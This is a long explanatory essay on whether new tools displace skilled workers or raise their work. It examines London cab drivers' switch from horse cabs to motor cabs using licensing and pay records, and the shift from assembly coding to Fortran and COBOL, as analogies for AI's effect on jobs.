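# Do new tools displace skilled workers or move them to higher-level work? The motor car and taxi driver comparison

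## The claim that tools move skilled work upward

New tools often take over part of a skilled job. Workers may then lose the job, or keep it and spend their time on the parts the tool cannot do. People who expect the second outcome commonly argue that tools have usually taken over the lower-level work while workers moved up to higher-level work. They rely heavily on two historical cases. Motor cars replaced cab horses, and cab drivers became taxi drivers. Compilers, programs that translate readable statements into machine instructions, took over work that assembly-language coders had done almost instruction by instruction, and the coders became software developers. People now use the same argument to predict the effects of AI systems that write code, draft documents and read medical scans.

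Testing this claim requires clear definitions. A *task* is one activity within a job, such as choosing a route or writing a function. An *occupation* is a recognised kind of job made up of a set of tasks. An *upward shift* occurs when workers in an occupation spend their time on higher-level tasks after a tool takes over the lower-level ones. *Displacement* is a fall in the number of people working in an occupation because a technology does their tasks. *Incumbents* are the people already in the occupation when the technology arrives. They need to be considered separately because an occupation can grow even as many of its incumbents lose their jobs.

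### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. A job is a bundle of tasks, some at a higher level than others.
2. The tool takes the lower-level tasks and leaves the higher-level ones.
3. Someone must still direct the tool.
4. The incumbents can do the work that remains, including directing the tool.
5. Demand for the product is large enough to employ them all, even though each now produces more.

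If all five hold, the incumbents move up and stay in work. But any one of them can fail while the others hold.

Few people dispute that jobs are bundles of tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians and manages staff. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, similarly distinguishes a job's purpose from its tasks, calling them "related but not the same" (Fortune, 2026). The premise is weakest for jobs that come close to a single task, because a tool that does that task leaves the worker nothing to move to.

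The second premise is shakier, since a tool can just as well take over the skilled part of a job. Autor and Thompson describe inventory clerks whose remaining work took less skill. Scanners and stock software took over the tracking and pricing calculations, which had needed training, and left the clerks mainly counting and stocking.

Premise 3 concerns control. A motor car needed a driver, and for about a century nobody had reason to think that would change. Driverless taxis remove that need by steering and choosing the route themselves, and the driver's remaining tasks, such as lifting luggage, may not be worth a wage.

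Private coachmen in the United States show how premise 4 can fail, and how the obstacle can later disappear. In the University of Houston's *The Chauffeur Problem*, John Lienhard, drawing on the historian Kevin Borg, explains that coachmen seemed the natural choice to look after their employers' first motor cars. But those cars needed constant repair and coachmen were not mechanics, so a new kind of employee replaced them. The cars later improved. *Coachmen Are Fast Becoming Chauffeurs*, a New York newspaper report from the years when motor cabs were replacing horse cabs, said that a chauffeur no longer had to be an experienced mechanic, and that coachmen were enrolling in large numbers at a school of automobile engineers. Whether workers can move to the new work therefore depends partly on how well developed the tool is when it reaches them.

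The last premise is about how output and productivity determine the number of workers. Employers want workers only for the product they make. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, gives the example of a restaurant, which needs someone to take orders but has no use for waiters as such. The number of workers in an occupation equals total output divided by output per worker. If a tool multiplies output per worker by p, and the quantity that customers buy grows by a factor of q, employment changes by a factor of q/p.

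Tim O'Reilly, who publishes books for programmers, makes this calculation in a 2025 essay on AI and coding. He supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive while the opportunities for useful programming grow twentyfold, so the world needs twice as many programmers. If the opportunities grew only fivefold, it would need half as many. O'Reilly assumes the twentyfold growth rather than estimating it. He accepts that employment starts to fall once customers have as much of a product as they want, and his forecast depends on his judgement that software is far from that point.

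### The driver and the horse

The motor-car comparison has no obvious originator. It appears in blogs, podcasts and interviews with executives, and its versions support quite different conclusions.

In the version of the claim closest to the five premises, the car replaced the horse and the driver stayed. The blogger Evis writes in *Is This Time Different?* that "a buggy driver could become a taxi driver," but goes on to argue that the parallel breaks down for AI. The records of a trade such as London's cabs can help show how many drivers switched from horses to cars.

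In other accounts, the worker moves into a related trade. The software developer Manuel Darcemont (2026), in *The last time my family was replaced by technology*, recalls a great-great-grandfather who shod horses in a French village, heard about the car and became a mechanic. Darcemont acknowledges that the story is limited evidence, because not every farrier made the change and a descendant would never have heard of those who did not.

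In a third version, the drivers lose their work, but the growing car industry makes up for it by hiring. Evis attributes this version to the All-In podcast, whose hosts pointed to the assembly-line jobs that the Model T created. Vincenzo Spiezia, an OECD official, gave a franker version in Robohub's *What coachmen from the 1920s can tell us about robots and jobs* (2016). Spiezia argued that coachmen were right to fear the car, and that their children and grandchildren found the new jobs in car repair, road building and tourism. The new jobs may therefore have benefited the country without helping older coachmen who lost their work.

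Only the cab driver who became a taxi driver might have moved to higher-level work, and even that is a generous description. The driver no longer had to feed and harness a horse but otherwise did much the same work, finding the way through traffic with a passenger behind. Evis calls the switch from horse to engine "just an implementation detail". The case is decent evidence that a new machine can still need a person to direct it, but poor evidence that the person's work rises to a higher level.

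Programming fits the claim better. An *abstraction layer* is a tool or language that lets a worker state what they want and handles the details below that. O'Reilly's essay describes a long series of them. The first programmers connected physical circuits for each calculation, and their successors entered binary instructions by flipping switches. Assembly language ended that practice, and after compiled languages such as Fortran and COBOL arrived, most programmers no longer wrote assembly. Each time, an old skill lost most of its value, and the result, O'Reilly writes, was "more programmers, not fewer". He thinks the next step up has already happened at companies such as Google, where software does most of the daily work of answering searches and the programmers act as its managers. Grady Booch, a veteran software engineer, made the same argument on a 2026 podcast, *The third golden age of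 software engineering*: "The entire history of software engineering is one of rising levels of abstraction." The programming version of the claim depends on whether AI is one more layer of this kind or can also decide what to build.

The rival reading of the same history compares the worker to the horse. Roger Gale, in *People Are Not Horses*, traces his son's fear of having no job to a 2014 video called *Humans Need Not Apply*, which used the collapse of the horse population as a warning about human labour. Barry Devlin presented both readings in TDWI's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). He accepted that coachmen had become drivers when the engine replaced the horse's muscle, but argued that driverless cars take over the driving skill itself, leaving no equivalent of the driver.

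*What do you mean by this time we are the horses?* (RethinkX, 2026) argues more generally that retraining worked in the past because each machine could do only some tasks, so displaced workers had other work to move to. Retraining stops working, it argues, if "the machine can also do whatever you retrain into". This is a stronger claim than Devlin's. A driverless car makes premise 3 false for drivers but leaves other occupations open to them, whereas a machine that can do every task leaves no higher-level work in any occupation.

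The two camps can agree about what happened to horses and cabmen but disagree about whether AI does work like the horse's, pulling the cab, or like the cabman's, driving it.

Some speakers mix the two readings. In a 2023 interview with Raconteur, a British business magazine, Harmeen Mehta, then chief digital and innovation officer of the telecoms company BT, dismissed the worry about lost jobs by saying "I don't know how horses felt when the car was invented", and added that the horses had not gone on strike. BT was then planning to cut 55,000 jobs, up to 10,000 of them through automation. Warrington (2023) reported in *BT tech chief sparks AI row after comparing humans to horses* that union chiefs attacked the analogy. BT replied that Mehta's metaphor was about people acquiring new skills as technology changes, according to Eastern Eye's *BT tech chief's horse-car analogy stirs AI job debate*.

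That is a fair account of the rest of the interview, in which Mehta said that people who reskill will have jobs and people who don't might not. But it fits the driver, and she had compared workers to the horses, which did not reskill. Her own example also suggests that reskilling can lead to new jobs for only a few workers. She had invited staff at BT's Belfast call centre to apply for technical jobs in her unit. About 50 applied, and four had gone on to full-time roles.

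People's commercial interests are a poor guide to which reading they will choose. Huang, who sells the chips that AI runs on, argued in remarks reported by Fortune (2026) that companies will hire more developers even if AI writes the code, because they will take on more ambitious projects. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has several times suggested that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. By mid-2026, as the writer Cal Newport noted, he was saying that AI would replace large parts of jobs and change what employees do, which is closer to premise 1.

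In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) observes that someone who expects AI to replace human work has reason to build up wealth now, before their skills lose value, while someone who expects AI to amplify human work should be building skills.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

"Will the job survive?" covers three separate questions: whether the occupation will continue to exist, whether the people now doing it will keep their work, and whether its pay and skill level will hold up.

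In an invented example, a country has 1,000 court transcribers, each with two years' training and a salary of $40,000. Ten years after speech-recognition software arrives, the country has 1,500, because transcripts have become cheap and courts order them for hearings that used to go unrecorded. The transcribers now correct the software's drafts, a job that takes six weeks to learn and pays $28,000. Of the original 1,000, 300 remain and 700 lost their posts to cheaper recruits. The occupation has grown by half, so there has been no displacement in the sense defined above, but most of the original transcribers have lost their jobs, and the work pays less and requires less skill.

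The US census counted 421,983 teamsters, the drivers of horse-drawn wagons, in 1910 and 350,657 in 1920. NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024) reports that their pay nevertheless rose relative to that of similar trades between 1917 and 1919, as young people avoided an occupation with no future, then fell sharply in the 1920s.

Forecasters who keep the three questions separate make claims that others can check. For example, web developer Laurie Voss predicts in *AI's effects on programming jobs* that there will be many more programmers, that the newcomers will earn less on average, and that jobs and salaries will not change for most existing programmers. A fall in average pay would fit that forecast, but heavy job losses among experienced programmers would count against it.

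*Exposure*, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, appears in most discussions of AI and work, but it is not enough to answer any of the three questions. Albrecht cites a well-known early estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of US workers. That estimate does not show whether employers will need fewer people or pay them less. Autor and Thompson warn that policymakers who overlook this limit might retrain "exposed" workers whose wages were about to rise.

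## What happened to London's cab drivers when motor cabs replaced horses

London is a good place to test the claim that horse-cab drivers became taxi drivers, because the police there licensed every cab and driver. Home Secretaries gave the totals in answers to members of Parliament, which are recorded in Hansard (1905), Hansard (1908), Hansard (1909), Hansard (1911) and Hansard (1916). For the years before the motor cab, W. J. Gordon's *The Horse World of London* (1893) gives figures based on police licences. In the table, a dash means that the minister gave no figure.

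| Date | Two-wheeled horse cabs | Four-wheeled horse cabs | All horse cabs | Motor cabs | Licensed cab drivers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1892 | 7,376 | 3,921 | 11,297 | 0 | 15,336 | Gordon |
| May 1905 | – | – | 10,983 | 3 | 12,763 | Hansard |
| 1906 | 6,648 | 3,844 | 10,492 | 96 | – | Hansard |
| 1907 | 5,952 | 3,866 | 9,818 | 723 | – | Hansard |
| July 1908 | 5,329 | 3,768 | 9,097 | 1,508 | – | Hansard |
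| July 1909 | 4,039 | 3,379 | 7,418 | 3,394 | – | Hansard |
| October 1911 | – | – | – | 7,476 | 8,105 (motor cabs only) | Hansard |
| July 1914 | – | – | 1,666 | 7,746 | 11,935 | Hansard |
| January 1916 | – | – | 946 | 5,813 | 9,164 | Hansard |

Three of London's cabs had engines in May 1905, and more than four in five did nine years later. The number of two-wheeled hansoms fell by 39 per cent between 1906 and July 1909, while the number of four-wheeled horse cabs fell by 12 per cent. The first taxis held two passengers, as a hansom did, so they probably competed for the same fares and left the four-wheelers with families and luggage. Gordon put the price of a new hansom at a hundred guineas (£105). A cab company secretary told a Home Office committee that a hansom was worth 30 shillings (£1.50) by 1911 (Commercial Motor, 1911).

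At first, taxis arrived faster than horse cabs left. London had 11,280 cabs of all kinds on 1 January 1909, slightly more than in 1905, according to another answer in Hansard (1909). The total fell to 9,412 by July 1914. A few horse cabs remained in service much longer, the last until 1946, according to Vauxhall History's *Taxis in Lambeth*.

### How much of the fall in drivers was due to the motor cab

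The number of licensed drivers fell by 22 per cent between Gordon's count and July 1914, from 15,336 to 11,935. Most of that fall came too early for the motor cab to explain it. The total was already down to 12,763 by May 1905, when only nine drivers held licences for mechanical cabs. It fell by another 828, or 6.5 per cent, from then until July 1914.

The usual explanation for the earlier decline is competition from other transport. Gordon described a shrinking cab trade at a time when the number of omnibuses had grown by 17 per cent in three years. He blamed the decline partly on the cost of a cab, but more on passengers' uncertainty about what fare would satisfy the driver. But between his count and 1905, the number of cabs fell by only 3 per cent, while the number of drivers fell by 17 per cent. London's licensed drivers per 100 cabs fell from 136 to 116, which suggests that a loss of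 passengers was not the only reason the number of drivers fell.

Stricter licensing is one possibility. A 1901 article reproduced by Victorian Voices said the police tests had become more severe over the previous five years, and quoted the cabmen's complaint: "Those hexams are getting wus and wus." Bassom, a police superintendent in the department that licensed cabs, contradicted this in 1911. Commercial Motor reported that he did not think the test of London routes had become harder in 25 years.

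After 1905, too, the motor cab was only one of several pressures. The number of licensed tramcars rose from 1,798 to 2,850 by July 1914, and by 1912 London had 2,908 motor buses and only 376 horse buses, according to Century Ireland's *The end of the horse?* (1913). A. Smith, president of the London Cabdrivers' Trade Union, told the 1911 committee that people who could well afford a cab were standing in crowded Underground trains at night. Fu-Chia Chen (2013), in *Cab Cultures in Victorian London*, argues instead that the motor cab replaced the horse cab, since other transport could not do the same job. The figures largely support Chen on the vehicles, because motor cabs filled most of the gap that horse cabs left. They did not fill all of it, and some passengers had presumably stopped taking cabs.

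The 6.5 per cent figure is also imprecise. The 1914 figures list "stage drivers and composite" licences separately (a stage carriage was a bus or tram). If a composite licence also allowed its holder to drive a cab, the count of cab drivers is too low. Some licences also did not belong to working drivers. The Home Secretary warned in Hansard (1912) that the 8,310 motor-cab drivers licensed during 1911 probably included more than 200 who had since died or lost their licences. With errors of that size, the motor cab may have reduced the number of London cab drivers slightly or not at all. The much larger drop between July 1914 and January 1916 came after the outbreak of war.

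The motor cab made little difference to the number of drivers. As the previous section explained, employment changes by q/p, the growth in output divided by the growth in output per worker. A taxi still carried one party at a time and needed one driver. George du Cros, who ran a fleet of 1,200, said that each taxi covered about 60 miles a day, 36 of them with a passenger. Gordon thought 40 miles was not unusual for a cab horse, and a well-run horse cab used two horses a day in turn. Such a cab may have covered about as much ground as a taxi, though over a longer day. Output per driver therefore probably rose much less than the change of vehicle would suggest, so the trade could keep most of its drivers without a surge in demand.

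### Idle taxis and cabmen without work

The number of drivers can hold steady while the drivers themselves change, and in 1909 many horse-cab drivers were in trouble. Hansard records that in April an MP, Major Anstruther-Gray, asked the Chancellor to cut the tax on horse cabs to relieve "the distress that threatens cabdrivers, through no fault of their own". Cabmen had also faced hardship well before the motor cab. The Spectator's *One hundred years ago* (1993) reprints an 1893 report in which a deputation of cabmen told the Home Secretary that many of them were "literally starving".

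In September 1909 a cable from London, printed in the Gisborne Times as *The Taxicar* (1909), reported that 1,000 taxis were standing idle for lack of competent drivers. The companies blamed the police, whose new requirements they considered too strict.

Licensing was an obstacle. The police issued separate licences for horse-drawn and mechanical vehicles, and a man who wanted to drive a taxi had to pass a driving test as well as an examination on London's streets. According to Hansard, in May 1909 a candidate could ordinarily take the driving test four times, and the limit had until recently been three. He had to wait 14 days after the first failure, a month after the second and two months after the third, so four attempts took at least three and a half months. Each attempt after the second cost 2s. 6d. (A pound was 20 shillings, written "s.", and a shilling was 12 pence, written "d.") Hansard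 also records an MP asking the Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, to drop the fee because most of the men were poor. Gladstone replied that it was needed to stop men from coming before they were ready and adding to the examiners' load.

In the six months to 20 November 1909, the police received 5,519 applications to drive motor carriages. Over the same period they recorded 4,836 attendances at driving tests and 3,421 at street examinations, as Gladstone reported in Hansard. The pass rate can't be calculated from these figures, because Gladstone did not say how many men passed, and a man who took the driving test three times counted as three attendances. In Gordon's time, 34% of candidates for a horse-cab licence failed the street examination.

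Knowing the streets was probably a great advantage for horse cabmen who switched to motor cabs in central London, long before satellite navigation made that knowledge less scarce. Suburban drivers had a harder time. In Hansard's *Taxicabs London*, an MP asked whether suburban cabmen hurt by competition from taxis could have suburban motor licences. Gladstone agreed, but only for men who knew all the places within a motor cab's range. Because that range was larger than a horse's, they had to know a larger area to do the same job.

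The drivers' union denied that there was a shortage at all, so licensing does not explain everything. In the Evening Post's *Ruined Taxi-Cab Trade* (1909), the union organiser J. Hampden Davis described men who waited at London's largest garage from 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. and left without a cab, and others who took a cab out but went home with less than 2s. for the day. Davis was speaking in the slack season, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

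The way companies paid their drivers explains more of the disagreement between them. A driver typically kept a quarter of the takings and paid for the petrol. Companies wanted more drivers because a cab left in the garage earned them nothing, but each additional cab on the streets meant fewer fares for existing drivers. Companies could therefore be short of drivers while drivers were short of fares. When a court of arbitration considered limits on the trade in 1912, the employers would accept a cap on the number of cabs but not on the number of drivers, according to Commercial Motor's *Text of London Taxicab Arbitrators' Award* (1912). The drivers blamed falling takings on an excess of cabs, yet they opposed a cap on cabs, perhaps because it would also have limited the number of jobs.

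Employers were still short of drivers in 1911. Commercial Motor's *Answers to Queries* (1911) told a reader that London cabs could not work two shifts a day because there were too few drivers. Davison Dalziel of the General Motor Cab Company said he would take on a thousand more if he could find them, and called the street examination "rather too stiff". His company's main garage already had about 1,700 drivers for 1,400 cabs, but he complained that many would not work a full week. L. Russell, one of his drivers, had told the committee at an earlier sitting that many men worked only four or five days because the police often took their cabs off the road as unfit.

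### How many horse cabmen switched, and on what terms

The number of drivers with motor licences rose from nine in May 1905 to 7,453 in March 1911. The best evidence of where they came from is from E. A. Greathed, who managed the National Motorcab Company. He told the committee that more than 300 of the company's 489 drivers were "old cabmen", presumably former horse-cab drivers. If other companies had a similar share, about 4,500 horse cabmen were driving taxis by the spring of 1911, a little over a third of all the drivers licensed in 1905. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one company, but it does show that switching was common.

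A driver could switch to motor cabs even after many years with horses. Russell had driven a horse cab for one firm for 16 years before spending three on motors, and Dalziel, who was arguing against him, held him up as an example of what a "steady and industrious man" could do. Neither the ministers' answers nor the employers' evidence broke the drivers down by age, so it is unknown whether older men managed the change as often. The oldest probably stayed with horse cabs until they retired.

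Retirement and ordinary turnover could have accounted for a good part of the decline in horse-cab drivers without many dismissals, provided that newcomers stopped joining. Gordon's figures imply that about 1,000 new drivers qualified each year in the early 1890s, or between 6 and 7 per cent of the total. If roughly as many left each year, about four in ten of the drivers working in 1905 would have left by 1914 even without motor cabs.

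Outsiders kept entering the trade. Greathed singled out a former footman whom his company had taught to drive. After two months on the road, the man was taking 45s. a day, nearly twice the company average. Du Cros produced the accounts of another man, who had never driven a cab before March 1911 and was already earning well, and said this proved "how unnecessary it is for a cabman to have 25 years' experience". If Greathed's company was typical, outsiders held up to four in ten of the new jobs. Some horse cabmen who could have done the work may have lost places to them, even though the occupation hardly shrank.

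Taxi drivers' earnings were fiercely disputed. In 1906 the first motor-cab companies had agreed to pay drivers 5s. a day plus 10 per cent of the takings. In 1907 the General Motor Cab Company offered 25 per cent, with the driver buying the petrol. Smith told the committee, as reported in Commercial Motor, that the union refused the offer but had to give way because so many men accepted it.

Russell calculated what a driver kept on a typical day, starting with a quarter of the average takings of just over 23s., or 5s. 9d. He subtracted 2s. for expenses, 8d. for station charges and cab attendance, and 1s. 6d. for the meals a man had to buy when he was out from nine in the morning until two the next morning. That left 1s. 7d. He estimated tips at 2s. 6d. for every pound taken, which would add nearly 3s.

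Estimates of a driver's weekly earnings varied by source. Two owner-drivers put an ordinary driver's income at between 20s. and 30s., one of them after deducting food. Du Cros, an employer, put it at 53s. 10d., including tips and after deducting petrol. Papers Past's *London's Taxicabs* reports that the *Daily Mail* stopped a driver at random and found from his records that he had averaged 35s. 6d. a week, including tips. That figure comes from one man, but he had no chance to prepare it for a committee.

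For comparison, a settlement in August 1911 gave London drivers of one-horse vans 27s. for a 72-hour week, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. Taxi driving probably paid somewhat better than work with horses outside the cab trade. It is harder to establish whether it paid better than driving a horse cab, because Gordon reports what the cabman paid to hire his cab, from 9s. a day in winter to 18s. in June, but not what he had left. The taxi driver's position then got worse. The arbitrators found in 1912 that takings were falling, and in January 1913 the men went on strike when the price of their petrol rose from 8d. to 1s. 1d. a gallon. They said the increase would cost them 8s. a week, according to Dominion's *Taxi-Cab Strike* (1913).

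Ownership changed more than pay did. Gordon counted over 3,500 owners for London's 11,297 cabs, many of whom must have had only one or two. By 1911 eleven companies owned about 6,000 of the city's roughly 7,000 taxis. A driver also needed more money to work for himself. A hansom and two horses had cost about £165 in Gordon's day, while one owner-driver in 1911 was paying £375, more than twice as much, for a taxi by instalments. Some drivers still managed to buy their own, and by 1913 they owned about 600 taxis.

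Horse cabmen who switched to motor cabs had to learn new controls and pass a new test, but little else about the job changed, so the work did not move to a higher level. Most London drivers had not fed or harnessed their own horses, so the motor did not relieve them of those tasks. Gordon explains that the cabman found the horse and cab ready in the morning and handed them back at the yard when he finished. Taxi drivers likewise did no repairs unless they owned their cabs.

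### The people who looked after the horses

People other than the drivers had done most of the work that motor cabs eliminated. The History of London's *Hansom cabs and horse-drawn omnibuses* describes yards where washers cleaned the cabs and horse-keepers groomed the horses. Farriers shod the horses. Between May 1905 and July 1914 the number of horse cabs fell by 85 per cent, and the work of keeping cab horses must have fallen by about as much. The number of licensed drivers fell by 6.5 per cent over the same period.

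The number of people affected is uncertain. The 1893 deputation of cabmen, who were asking for help, said that 120,000 people depended on the cab trade, a figure that must include families. They also claimed that there were 25,000 horses, while Gordon estimated 15,000 at most.

These workers had different prospects. Washers were still needed because taxis got dirty too, and one owner-driver's weekly garage bill covered washing and cleaning. Dalziel said that London's taxi owners employed about 20,000 men, including drivers, washers and other labour. That seems high for a city with fewer than 7,500 motor-cab drivers, but the garages clearly had much work besides driving. Some of it was for fitters, who inspected and adjusted the engines. A horse-keeper's experience did not prepare him for that work, but a farrier knew metalwork, which may have helped the French farrier in the previous section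 become a mechanic.

As cab yards closed, horse-keepers could look for the same work in goods yards. The 1911 settlement for London's van drivers also covered stablemen, at 27s. a week, so goods yards were still employing them. That work lasted until motor lorries replaced the horse-drawn vans too.

Occupational counts can hide or exaggerate such changes, depending on how they define the occupation. London's total for cab drivers included both horse and motor drivers, so a man who switched stayed in the figures. Had London counted only horse-cab drivers, the occupation would have appeared close to extinction by 1914. In the US census figures for teamsters, by contrast, a man who moved from a wagon to a motor lorry would disappear, although he was still hauling goods.

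### Owners who drove themselves

Private coachmen risked losing their work to employers who drove themselves, a threat that cab drivers largely escaped. Many coachmen retrained as chauffeurs, as the previous section described, and at first their employers needed them. But unlike a horse, a car did not need daily feeding or grooming after a journey, and it could be left unattended in the street. Once cars also became reliable and easy to start, an owner who was willing to drive had little need for a chauffeur. Over the following decades, most car owners came to drive themselves.

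A tool can displace skilled workers by making their task easy enough for customers to do themselves, even if the machine cannot do it alone. The five-premise argument does not account for this. Its third premise, that someone must still direct the tool, was true of the private car, but the driver no longer had to be an employee.

Cabs also lost some business when people bought their own cars. The Gisborne Times article *The Days of the Cab* (1908) reported that in Wellington, New Zealand, many former cab users now had their own cars and preferred them, while others took a penny tram to the theatre. London's cabmen had reason to worry about private cars too, because the people who owned or hired private carriages, whom Gordon had called "the cabmen's best friends", were among those most able to afford a car.

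## How higher-level programming languages changed programmers' work, and whether AI is another such layer

Programming languages are a better test than the motor cab of whether new tools move skilled workers to higher-level work. They have raised the level at which programmers work several times since the 1950s, whereas the motor cab left cab drivers' work at much the same level.

A small example shows which decisions each language takes over. Suppose a programmer wants to calculate a taxi fare in pence, made up of a fixed charge and a rate for each mile. In C, a high-level language from the 1970s, one line is enough:

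`fare = base + rate * miles;`

A compiler turns that line into instructions for a particular processor. Assembly language is a readable form of those instructions, with roughly one line for each. On the ARM processors found in most phones, a simple translation looks like this. (The names beginning with "w" are registers, the few storage slots inside the processor where it does arithmetic.)

| Assembly instruction | What it does |
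| --- | --- |
| `ldr w1, [sp, #12]` | Copies the fixed charge from memory into register 1 |
| `ldr w2, [sp, #8]` | Copies the rate into register 2 |
| `ldr w3, [sp, #4]` | Copies the miles into register 3 |
| `mul w2, w2, w3` | Multiplies the rate by the miles |
| `add w0, w1, w2` | Adds the fixed charge |
| `str w0, [sp]` | Stores the fare in memory |

An assembly programmer chooses the instructions, their order, the register for each number and where each value is kept in memory. In C, the compiler makes these choices. A good compiler may even replace the multiplication and the addition with a single instruction that does both, and the programmer need not know that such an instruction exists.

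Assembly also hides a level of detail, because the processor accepts only numbers. A program called an assembler turns `add w0, w1, w2` into the binary digits 00001011 00000010 00000000 00100000, which encode the operation and the three registers. People who wrote machine code by hand had to know these codes and work out numerical memory addresses, which they often had to correct after inserting a new instruction.

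The C programmer still decides on the formula and on how to treat part of a mile. If the program stores 2.7 in a variable declared as a whole number, C drops the fraction and keeps 2. This may give the wrong fare, but the rule is documented and always the same. An AI coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that can write, run and correct code over many steps. Someone who asks one to "work out the taxi fare" may also hand over the decision about how to treat part of a mile. Unless the agent asks, or finds the answer in existing code, it has to choose a rule itself.

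### "Automatic programming" and the programmers who resisted it

The idea that computers might take over programmers' work is almost as old as programming. In a 1947 lecture, Alan Turing said that the programmers of his planned computer were liable to be replaced, according to a review of a history of the occupation in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013). By the 1950s the idea was usually called "automatic programming". The same review explains that the phrase expressed a hope that computer users would write their own programs instead of relying on specialists, not that programs would write themselves. Scientists would use Fortran, and business people would use COBOL.

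Employers had a strong financial reason to want higher-level languages. John Backus led the IBM team that built Fortran, the first such language to be widely used. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he recalls that in 1954 a computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer. Finding and fixing mistakes also took a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of the cost of running a computer, and that share would grow as computers became cheaper.

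Many programmers were hostile to higher-level languages. Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, describes them as a "priesthood" who believed that only they could write an efficient program. They welcomed simple aids that removed clerical work, but scorned plans to open programming to everyone else. Some had even opposed letting people enter ordinary decimal numbers.

Their doubts also had a technical basis. Existing automatic systems slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten, and promoters oversold them. According to Backus, some systems reputed to have almost human understanding turned out to perform clerical tasks clumsily. Most IBM customers who heard about Fortran in 1954 and 1955 did not believe it would produce efficient programs.

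Fortran had to overcome that objection on the IBM 704, where inefficiency was easy to see. Earlier machines spent most of their time on slow arithmetic routines, so a little waste hardly mattered, but the 704 had fast arithmetic built into its hardware. Backus's team feared that users would reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

Handling tables of numbers efficiently was one of the Fortran compiler's hardest tasks. To find the entry in row I and column J, a simple compiler would multiply the column number by the length of a column every time. A skilled programmer stepping through the table in order would instead add a fixed amount to the previous address. The Fortran compiler used the same shortcut when a loop statement controlled the row and column numbers. It also decided how to allocate the machine's three index registers, which helped keep track of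 positions in tables. These were expert decisions, and Backus writes that the resulting code startled the programmers who studied it.

The Fortran compiler was ready in April 1957. For more than two years before that, the team had always expected to finish in about six months. Programmers adopted it quickly. In an April 1958 survey of 26 sites with an IBM 704, more than half used Fortran for most of their problems.

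The team's forecast about labour was much less accurate. In its 1954 report, the team wrote that Fortran should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", which Backus later called hopelessly optimistic. Programmers still had to write and debug code in Fortran.

COBOL brought people with less technical training into programming. Haldar writes in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* that companies could train ordinary employees to be useful COBOL programmers in a few months. In a 1965 briefing, the computer maker Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still beat COBOL for efficiency, but asked how many such people a typical site could find or even needed. Assembly programmers could therefore lose the advantage their skill had given them even if they were right about the quality of hand-written code.

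People have repeatedly claimed that programming was about to become automatic. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas, who was arguing that nobody could write trustworthy software for President Reagan's planned missile defence, wrote that "automatic programming" had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. In the 1940s the term meant using an assembler, which saved people from punching holes in paper tape themselves, and later it meant using Fortran. Parnas argued that if a specification describes the steps of a calculation, writing it is programming.

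### Which programming jobs grew and which disappeared

The number of programmers has clearly grown enormously since then. In the autumn of 1958, only about 60 sites had an IBM 704, one of the leading scientific computers of the day. O'Reilly now counts tens of millions of people, apparently worldwide, who write web and mobile applications and the software behind them. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first counts computer sites and the second counts people.

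The share of the growth that came from better languages is much harder to determine, because computers also became far cheaper over the same period and new uses appeared, such as the web. O'Reilly credits falling software costs with much of the increase but gives no counts by date that would separate the causes.

Changing job titles make it hard to count programmers over time. Haldar notes that "analyst" became a common title in the 1960s, as the emphasis moved from coding to deciding what a program should do. Many people who do similar work today call themselves software developers or engineers. A count of only "programmers" can therefore fall while the wider occupation grows, just as a count of London's horse-cab drivers would have left out the men who moved to taxis.

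Some jobs did disappear, including those of keypunch operators, who typed programmers' handwritten sheets and business records onto punched cards. Their work ended because terminals let programmers and clerks type directly into a computer, and compilers had little to do with it.

It is more doubtful that compilers eliminated the job of "coder", because coding may rarely have been a separate job. In many histories, a programmer planned the calculation and a lower-ranking coder turned the plan into machine instructions, which is work a compiler would have taken over nearly all of. But *The Myth of the Coder*, an article by historians who studied early uses of "programmer" and "coder", found almost no evidence that the words described separate jobs in practice, since the same people usually did both. The 2013 review raises a similar doubt, noting that John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine, who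 wrote early guides to programming, expected every mathematician to be able to do part of the coding.

If these historians are right, compilers mostly took over a task, and the people who had done it still had other work they already knew how to do. That makes compilers a favourable case for the argument that new tools move skilled workers to higher-level work.

The growth in the number of programmers doesn't show how individual assembly programmers fared. Some kept writing assembly, because software that controlled hardware or had to run very fast still needed it. Others presumably learned Fortran or COBOL and competed with newcomers who had trained for a few months. The available histories describe their attitudes in more detail than their careers.

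### Why programmers could stop reading machine code

Most programmers today never look at the machine instructions their programs become. They don't need to, because compilers have a precise input language, produce repeatable output and let programmers trace errors to the source code.

Early language designers had to work deliberately to make their languages precise. Fortran's designers at first planned to let a formula mix whole numbers with decimals, and wrote rules for interpreting the mixture. They then banned most such formulas because they thought users should know when a number changed type. In 1959, while describing a later language, Backus found that the lack of exact definitions was causing difficulties. He adapted a notation from the logician Emil Post to specify which sequences of symbols were valid. Peter Naur improved the notation and used it to define the language ALGOL 60.

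Repeatability means that the same source code, compiler and settings produce the same program, apart from incidental details such as dates. A different compiler may choose different instructions, but it must preserve the meaning that the language assigns to the source code. In 1957 it was already hard to predict which instructions the Fortran compiler would produce. The same loop statement might produce none in one program and many in another, but users could accept this because the programs gave the right answers.

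The ability to trace errors to the source code developed more slowly. The first operator's manual for Fortran had 32 pages of error stops, many with instructions to get off the machine, correct the formula and start again. But the compiler could sometimes identify an error exactly. When a group at Westinghouse received an unlabelled deck of cards and guessed that it was Fortran, their first test produced a message about a missing comma in a particular statement. The program then printed 28 pages of correct results, with a few formatting errors. Later compilers gave clearer messages, and debugging tools can now usually show which line of source code was running when a program failed.

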